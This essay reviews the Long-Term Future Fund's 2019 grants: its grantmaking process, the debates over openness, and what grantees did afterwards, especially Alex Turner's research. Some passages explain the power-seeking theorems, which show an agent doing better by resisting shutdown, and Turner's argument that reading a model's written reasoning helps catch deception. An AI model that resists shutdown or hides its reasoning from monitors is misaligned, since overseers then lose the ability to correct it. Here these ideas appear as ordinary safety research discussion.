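At about $84 an hour, 500 hours would have cost $42,000, or 4.5% of the money recommended. That rate comes from Habryka's calculation of the cost of handling a grant, in which he valued one CEA employee at $168,000 a year. Another commenter had suggested spending about 5% of the fund on staff to chase missing information, filter out unsuitable applications and send brief feedback. Habryka was open to hiring someone part-time but did not know who would manage them. He thought the main obstacle was that very few people had a record of good judgement in this area, and nearly all of them had other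 full-time jobs.

Habryka also argued that the fund assessed its grants more thoroughly per dollar than almost any other funder in the field. His own guesses don't support this by hours alone. He thought BERI had two people giving away about $5 million a year, or roughly 800 hours per million dollars, and that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people giving away at least $100 million, or no more than 400 hours per million. The April round took about 87 hours per million. But Habryka was also counting the members' judgement and the time they spent keeping up with the field in their ordinary work. It is reasonable to count these when the applicant works on a familiar problem with familiar people, but they are less useful for judging someone nobody has heard of.

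One critic proposed judging applications blind, on the quality of the plan. This would remove favouritism, but Habryka estimated that without information about the applicants, the average grant would do harm. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group whose application had failed, made a more promising suggestion. Habryka had admitted he was uncomfortable judging its work with policymakers. Seth, replying for GCRI, proposed sending applications to outside reviewers who knew the subject, and offered to review some himself. Peer review would have supplied expertise without taking much of the fund members' time, though in such a small field the reviewers would often have been the applicants' friends or competitors.

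The same disagreement continued when the fund closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explained that they had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. The manager argued that full-time grantmakers rarely know any area deeply enough to back a good idea that others overlook, but conceded that dedicated staff helped greatly in getting through many small applications. EA Funds has given the successor fund a full-time head and is hiring a second full-time grantmaker.

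### Runway and the Lee grant

Lauren Lee had worked at CFAR for about two years and asked for $20,000 to spend a year developing new projects, including one-to-one sessions and workshops for people working on existential risk. Habryka argued for giving her runway because salaries in the field were low, as he had for Tegan McCaslin. He would have preferred employers to pay more but did not expect them to do so soon. He hoped Lee would write up her ideas, and said he was unlikely to recommend a second grant unless she had an exciting new project.

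One commenter accepted the case for supporting promising newcomers, but thought that someone with two years in the field should be able to show more. Much of the plan resembled CFAR's own work, and the commenter asked why a former employee was better placed to do it. The commenter also complained that organisations had a history of giving what were essentially "sinecures" to members of the Bay Area community, and a second critic used the same word. Another reader suggested phrasing the objection differently, saying that people in Lee's position should have funds available, but perhaps not from the Long-Term Future Fund. CEA later took a similar position when it refused the revised grant as outside the fund's scope.

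"Sinecure" is too strong a word for a single payment with a demanding test for renewal, but the objection about the source is a good one. If low pay is the cause, employers can fix it with better salaries or severance pay, which would reach everyone who leaves. A fund that pays people after they leave helps only applicants its members happen to favour. CFAR, Lee's former employer, received $150,000 in the same round.

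Another reader suggested the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, as a much cheaper kind of runway. The hotel gave people almost free room and board while they worked on projects related to effective altruism. Supporting each person cost about $7,500 a year, so Lee's $20,000 would have paid for two years and eight months. The reader also saw the hotel as insurance, because people who could count on it could donate savings they would otherwise keep for an emergency. Others pointed out that some people would take advantage of this, and that a shock to the whole movement could put many of its employees out of work at once.

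The hotel had applied to the fund without success, and Habryka published his feedback with the permission of Greg, who ran the hotel. Habryka liked the idea of a safety net for people who took risks, but he worried that the hotel had sought press coverage, that it might attract frustrated people who would come into conflict with the rest of the movement, and that nobody seemed ready to manage it. Greg replied that journalists had turned up uninvited and that he had refused about 20 later requests. Habryka mostly withdrew his objection about the press and said he would now favour a grant to cover the hotel's next year.

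He did not want the hotel to screen its guests strictly, because people would then feel less free to take risks or criticise powerful institutions. The same argument applies to the fund, since an applicant who needs a well-connected referee has a reason not to offend well-connected people. The hotel could be less selective because each place cost so little. But a place there was not a full substitute for a grant, because McCaslin wanted to try out at several organisations and Lee wanted to work with the staff of others, which would have been difficult from Blackpool.

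### Whether other donors would have paid

One commenter estimated that 20 of the 23 grants, worth $673,150 or 73% of the money, went to projects that neither individual donors nor large funders would have supported. After removing four that other readers had disputed (the books, two grants to people without a specific project, and the grant for the prediction site Metaculus), the commenter counted 16 grants worth $535,150, or 58%. The commenter considered this a great improvement on the year before.

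The 20 grants are all those that did not go to CFAR, MIRI or Ought, so the count is right only if no other donor would have found any of them. That is doubtful in several cases. A sister fund was already sharing the cost of Lucius Caviola's research, and CEA's EA Grants programme had considered paying for AI Safety Camp. One reader had been thinking of supporting Robert Miles through the crowdfunding site Patreon. EA Funds recorded that private donors also paid for both of the grants that CEA did not, although Lee's donor already knew of her application. The Moscow community centre Kocherga is better evidence for the commenter's view, since the sister fund had turned it down before the Long-Term Future Fund funded it.

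Even a correct count would measure novelty rather than value. A fund that gave $30,000 each to randomly chosen strangers would score 100%. Removing the disputed grants doesn't solve this, because an undisputed grant can still be useless. The commenter made no claim about how good the grants were and suggested following up with the recipients and publishing the results.

A critic asked why the fund had given grants to forecasting projects instead of buying shares in them. Ozzie Gooen replied that the need to make a profit tends to push aside experimental and charitable aims. He had considered building a business around Guesstimate, but the versions likely to sell were specialised tools, such as one for estate agents, that would have been of little use to effective altruists.

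The November 2019 edition of *Long-Term Future Fund* describes a project that investors did fund. The fund gave $20,000 to Roam Research, which made note-taking software, and planned no further grants because it expected venture capitalists to take over. Roam soon raised its first round of investment and told Habryka that the security of the grant had helped. A project that attracts other funders can therefore still benefit from getting money earlier, which a simple count of overlooked grants misses.

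### Criticism and openness

The fund members who explained their grants most fully received most of the criticism. Zhu gave only a few sentences of reasons for each of his three alignment grants, worth $90,000 in total, and readers hardly discussed them. They argued at length about the $28,000 grant for books. The book grant was unusually easy to criticize, but a fund member who compared the two reactions might well decide to write less.

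Several readers of *Long-Term Future Fund* worried about the effects of hostile criticism. One called the report more informative than a typical one from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and warned that making Habryka defend every write-up against uncharitable and sometimes rude comments would discourage him from writing more. Another thought the hostility would make it harder to recruit good fund members. A potential applicant to the fund disagreed, arguing that nobody improves without criticism and that grantmakers should welcome it even when it is unfair. A fourth reader argued that the fund needed better criticism rather than more, since the page had over 100 comments.

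Habryka wanted people to feel free to post their immediate reactions, as long as they described what they had noticed and felt before passing judgement. When a reader later asked about the experience, he replied briefly that he was "quite happy with the reception" and thought the discussions had turned out well.

The write-ups later got shorter. In November 2019, Habryka apologised that they lacked the detail of past rounds. He said the team had been short of time because it was reorganising, discussing the fund's scope and raising money. He covered 15 grants totalling $471,000, mostly in a paragraph or two each, and hoped to publish fuller reasons within a few weeks.

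He had not done so by the next spring. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he explained that the pandemic had disrupted his plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add, and he hoped to explain why later. He gave himself only a 40% chance of writing longer explanations for that round or the next. Other members had begun to write more. Adam Gleave, who was on trial as a fund member, described the main risks of a grant to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, and the adviser Jonas Vollmer estimated a 35% chance that a planned encyclopedia of effective altruism would be well maintained in the long run.

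Lack of time is the better-supported reason for the change, because Habryka did not mention hostile comments in either explanation and had kept answering questions after the April 2019 thread. Criticism may still have contributed, since he did not give all his reasons for losing enthusiasm, and answering 242 comments also takes time.

The fund later let applicants choose whether it would publish a report on their grant, and its application text encouraged people who preferred private funding to apply. This protects individuals from the kind of public argument that Lee's application set off, but it also makes the fund harder for donors to judge, because the grants most likely to cause an argument may be the ones that recipients prefer to keep private.

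EA Funds describes the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as "transparent by default". The fund plans to list public grants in a database and publish quarterly reports, with totals by subject and size and write-ups of representative grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026. Private grants will appear only in the totals. The fund will support individuals as well as organisations, but a donor who wants to know why it backed a particular person may find only a database entry.

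Habryka was still a member of the old fund when it announced its closure in August 2026, but EA Funds does not list him among the new fund's staff or advisers. He had recently started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which evaluators rank projects and donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. The old fund's managers planned to spend up to three-quarters of their remaining money, about $2.8 million, mainly through the platform's first round, with Habryka taking part. Lightcone waived its 5% fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed this but thought the fees were the lesser problem, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

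## What the grantees did afterwards

Three questions about the grantees are easy to confuse: whether they did the proposed work, whether they went on to notable careers, and whether the grants changed what they did. There is little evidence on the third, because it depends on what they would have done without the money.

### Sempere's evaluation

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an evaluation of the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had received grants in both rounds, suggested the project. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and used what he found to judge how well the grant had gone. He consulted few other people and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

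| Outcome | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** | |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

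Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as he expected or better. He had too little information to judge another six. Without those six the share is 65%, and if they had all gone well it would be 74%. The six were also larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000, so the possible range is wider when measured by money, from 41% to 76%.

Sempere reported "a 30 to 40% success rate" without explaining how he got it. The figure would fit if he had included the five excluded grants in the total, since 11 of 28 is 39% and the successful grants received 33% of all the money. But this would count as failures grants that he had declined to judge.

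At first he was inclined to treat a lack of public information as a bad sign. He then followed up on some of the grants and learned that several people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess, so 48% looks too low. But people are more likely to publicise a project that went well, so 65% may be too high.

Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table can't show whether it was, because hits-based giving depends on how good the few best results are, and a small project that slightly exceeded modest hopes would be in the same row as one that changed a field. The grades also depend on what Sempere expected of each grant.

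He kept most of his individual assessments private, because a wrong or unwelcome judgement could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared them with some of the fund's members, and a few told him the assessments were at least somewhat useful. Readers can check his reasoning for only two grants, those to Robert Miles and Vyacheslav Matyuhin.

He observed that grantees with experience in the work they had applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. He suggested that people often pursue something for free, show that they can do it, and get paid for it later. This would be a good reason to fund people with a track record, but it also makes it harder to attribute their success to the grant, since someone already doing the work unpaid might have continued anyway.

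### Projects that were already under way

Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund backed him. Sempere counted nine videos in the two years after the grant, which averaged 107,000 views, or about 963,000 in total. Assuming that Miles received one $39,000 grant a year, Sempere calculated a cost of 7 cents a view, though two such grants total $78,000, which works out to about 8 cents. Including the roughly $12,000 a year that Miles received from Patreon supporters raises the cost to about 11 cents. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be pretty cheap.

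Miles clearly did the work he had proposed, and Sempere graded the grant more successful than expected. The rise in views is weaker evidence that the grant caused the success. Miles was already making videos before he received it, a channel's audience often grows as subscribers accumulate, and one very popular video can raise the average of nine a lot. Sempere also pointed out that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and he could not measure those effects.

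Matyuhin made the most direct claim that a grant had mattered, telling Sempere that the $50,000 had kept Kocherga, his community centre in Moscow, open until 2020, after which it became financially independent. By 2021 it had moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations. Habryka had cited roughly 100 attendees a week in *Long-Term Future Fund*, so the grant seems to have preserved Kocherga rather than enlarged it. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected and thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

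Matyuhin's account of Kocherga needing a rescue is believable, because his application had asked for help with current expenses until the centre became profitable. But recipients have a reason to speak well of a grant, and Habryka had described Kocherga as already financially self-sustaining. Even so, Matyuhin's account is better evidence of the money's effect than anything in Miles's viewing figures.

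Anthony Aguirre had asked for $150,000 to expand the prediction site Metaculus, and the fund gave him $70,000. Habryka had said in advance that he was worried nobody worked on Metaculus full-time and hoped the grant would help it hire someone who would. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report, he wrote that, as far as he knew, it now had a full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu. He had also changed his mind about the Good Judgment Project, a rival with far more resources. He now saw significant advantages in Metaculus because forecasters could enter whole probability distributions and its team was better at choosing questions he cared about.

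The fund gave Metaculus another $65,000, which brought the total to $135,000. Habryka was judging the results of his own recommendation, but he had published one of his tests beforehand. He did not say whether the first grant had helped pay for Besiroglu.

### Turner's research after the grant

Alex Turner had been developing impact measures since the spring of 2018, a year before the fund gave him $30,000. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said his paper on Attainable Utility Preservation was originally a way to demonstrate the method, but also became the basis for how he thought about side effects.

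He then tried AUP outside the small gridworlds of that paper. His research page describes *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which used a larger, more chaotic game. The agent had to destroy red dots and finish the level, and it received no explicit penalty for damaging the fragile green patterns there. With AUP, it avoided the patterns and still destroyed the red dots. This partly answers the critics who had doubted that the method would work beyond toy environments, though a game is still far simpler than the real world.

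In the autumn of 2019, Turner began trying to prove something more general. Researchers had long suspected that very different goals would lead an agent to some of the same behaviour, such as staying switched on, because an agent that has been switched off can achieve hardly anything. Turner wanted to derive this mathematically. He defined the power an agent has in a situation s as its average ability to achieve a goal from there:

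POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over many possible goals, each represented by a reward function R. V(s) is the total reward the agent could collect from s onwards by pursuing that goal as well as possible. Turner subtracts R(s), the reward for the present situation, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

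Suppose that the agent's next move takes it to a final situation where it will stay forever, and that each goal gives each final situation a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach only one, it will get 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. With two, it can pick the better one, and its power is 2/3. With nine, its power is 9/10. If there are ten final situations and one of them is being shut down, then for about nine goals in ten the agent does better by staying on.

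The idea grew out of AUP, which penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve a few random goals. POWER averages that ability over a range of goals. The work was also relevant to corrigibility, one of the two topics in Turner's application, since an agent that does better by staying on has a reason to resist being switched off.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proved that similar results hold in many environments where people can shut down or destroy the agent. It was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as the AUP paper on complex environments was the year before. A 2022 follow-up extended the results to agents that don't choose perfectly. Turner counted 281 theorems in his thesis. He therefore did a lot of publishable research close to what he had proposed.

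Turner wrote in October 2024 that his work on impact measures "has not yet mattered" for advanced AI. He had expected AI systems to learn mainly by trial and error in simulated games and to need real-world robotics, but they learned language and general concepts instead. He now found it hard to imagine a robot based on a language model understanding that its owner wanted a clean room and still breaking the vases to finish faster. He thought his impact measure, attainable utility preservation, might one day teach AI agents to check with their users before doing something drastic, but that simply asking them to check might be enough.

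Turner was more critical of the power-seeking papers. They treat reward as the agent's goal, but he had come to believe that rewards during training shape an AI system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. The theorems still hold for the best possible way to pursue a random goal, but training doesn't pick goals at random or produce perfect agents. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people about this.

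Turner's later assessment partly supports Habryka's doubts about impact measures, though Turner had his own reasons, mostly that AI had developed in a direction he hadn't expected. Habryka never specified which philosophical assumptions he found dubious, so it is impossible to tell whether he had noticed the same mistake.

### Turner's later career

Turner spent most of 2022 developing shard theory with Quintin Pope. The theory holds that people and trained AI systems have many goals that become active in particular situations, rather than one fixed goal that governs everything they do. At the end of the year he moved to experiments because AI was advancing quickly, he wanted to have a concrete effect, and he had grown tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Habryka had particularly admired his habit of publishing ideas there early and asking for criticism.

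In 2023, Turner popularised steering vectors, a way to change what an AI model does without retraining it. He first used one on a small network that guided a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Subtracting a particular pattern from the network's internal activity made the mouse ignore the cheese. He and his students then applied the method to the language model GPT-2-XL. They recorded the model's activity on contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference to its activity while it was writing, which shifted the tone of the text.

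Turner says that dozens of papers followed up this kind of work in 2023 and 2024. He also reports that while he was at Google DeepMind, he and a colleague tried and failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering. Steering vectors are probably a better example of a hit than his research as a student. But he discovered them nearly four years after the grant, after abandoning much of his earlier approach, so it is hard to credit the fund with them.

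By November 2023 Turner was a research scientist on an alignment team at Google DeepMind. He resigned on 9 June 2026 because Google had signed a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) recounts that he had written a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Senior policy staff never got back to him about it. He wrote that the contract contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that he had criticised the deal publicly while still an employee.

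Turner considered the deal a safety problem as well as an ethical one. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he argued that one of the best ways to catch a deceptive AI system is for trained people to read its written reasoning. Google could not do this inside an isolated military data centre, and he expected the military would not, by default, have suitable staff to do it. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay in July.

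MATS's *Team Shard* page, which invites applications to a winter 2027 research training programme, lists Turner as an independent researcher and one of two mentors, alongside Alex Cloud, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Turner has mentored at MATS since winter 2023, so he has also helped other people enter the field, as Habryka had hoped his example would. At a summit in October 2026, Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and urged companies to slow their largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

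Turner's notable career supports Habryka's decision to bet on him despite doubting his research direction. It is much less clear how much the $30,000 contributed. Turner began the power-seeking work within months of receiving the grant, so it may well have given him time he needed. But he had designed AUP while supporting himself by teaching, other researchers already thought highly of him, and he also worked for years at the lab of Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher. The grant most plausibly let him do some of his research a few months earlier.

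Adam Gleave used a similar argument in April 2020, when the fund gave $10,000 to Vincent Luczkow, a master's student in Montreal who was about to start a PhD. Gleave had noticed that money worries made many American PhD students less productive, particularly those without savings, and thought a small grant could free up a student's time. Luczkow's project was on "counterfactual impact minimization", so the fund was again supporting work on limiting an AI system's impact, a year after Habryka had expressed doubts about it.

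### Grants whose results are harder to see

Publications are a poor measure of whether the grant to Tegan McCaslin succeeded, because Habryka recommended it mainly to give her financial runway. It could have succeeded even if she had finished none of her proposed projects, as long as she found a better place to work than she otherwise would have. Even a good paper on evolution and AI would not show that she had needed the runway.

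Renewals are also weak evidence of whether these grants worked. The April 2020 round included no grant to McCaslin, Turner or Jacob Lagerros. When a funder is trying to build an organisation, a second grant, like the one to Metaculus, is usually a good sign. But an individual living on a grant may not apply again because they have found a job, which is what the funder wanted.

Lagerros's forecasting platform is hard to evaluate for a different reason. When the fund made its decision, Metaculus was already helping him and Ben Goldhaber set up a private version of its site for questions about AI. A search like Sempere's would find little evidence of a private platform, even if researchers used it every day. Judging it would require knowing how many questions they asked, how accurate the forecasts were, and whether the forecasts changed anyone's decisions. Lagerros also had money from two other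 funders, so it would be hard to tell which funder had made the difference.

Alex Zhu's three grantees, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, did deconfusion research, which can stay in private notes and conversations for a long time. MIRI researchers were due to assess their work and were better placed to do so than Sempere, but Zhu did not say whether they would publish their conclusions.

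MIRI's own work was difficult for outsiders to judge. Helen Toner acknowledged this when she recommended another $100,000 for MIRI in April 2020. She explained that it kept much of its research private and that much of the rest did not fit into an existing academic discipline. She therefore gave weight to outside reviewers, especially *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of one of MIRI's papers on decision theory. Donors could look up that paper and the journal's reputation. To judge Zhu's grantees, they would have to rely on MIRI's opinion, which they could do only if they knew what it was.
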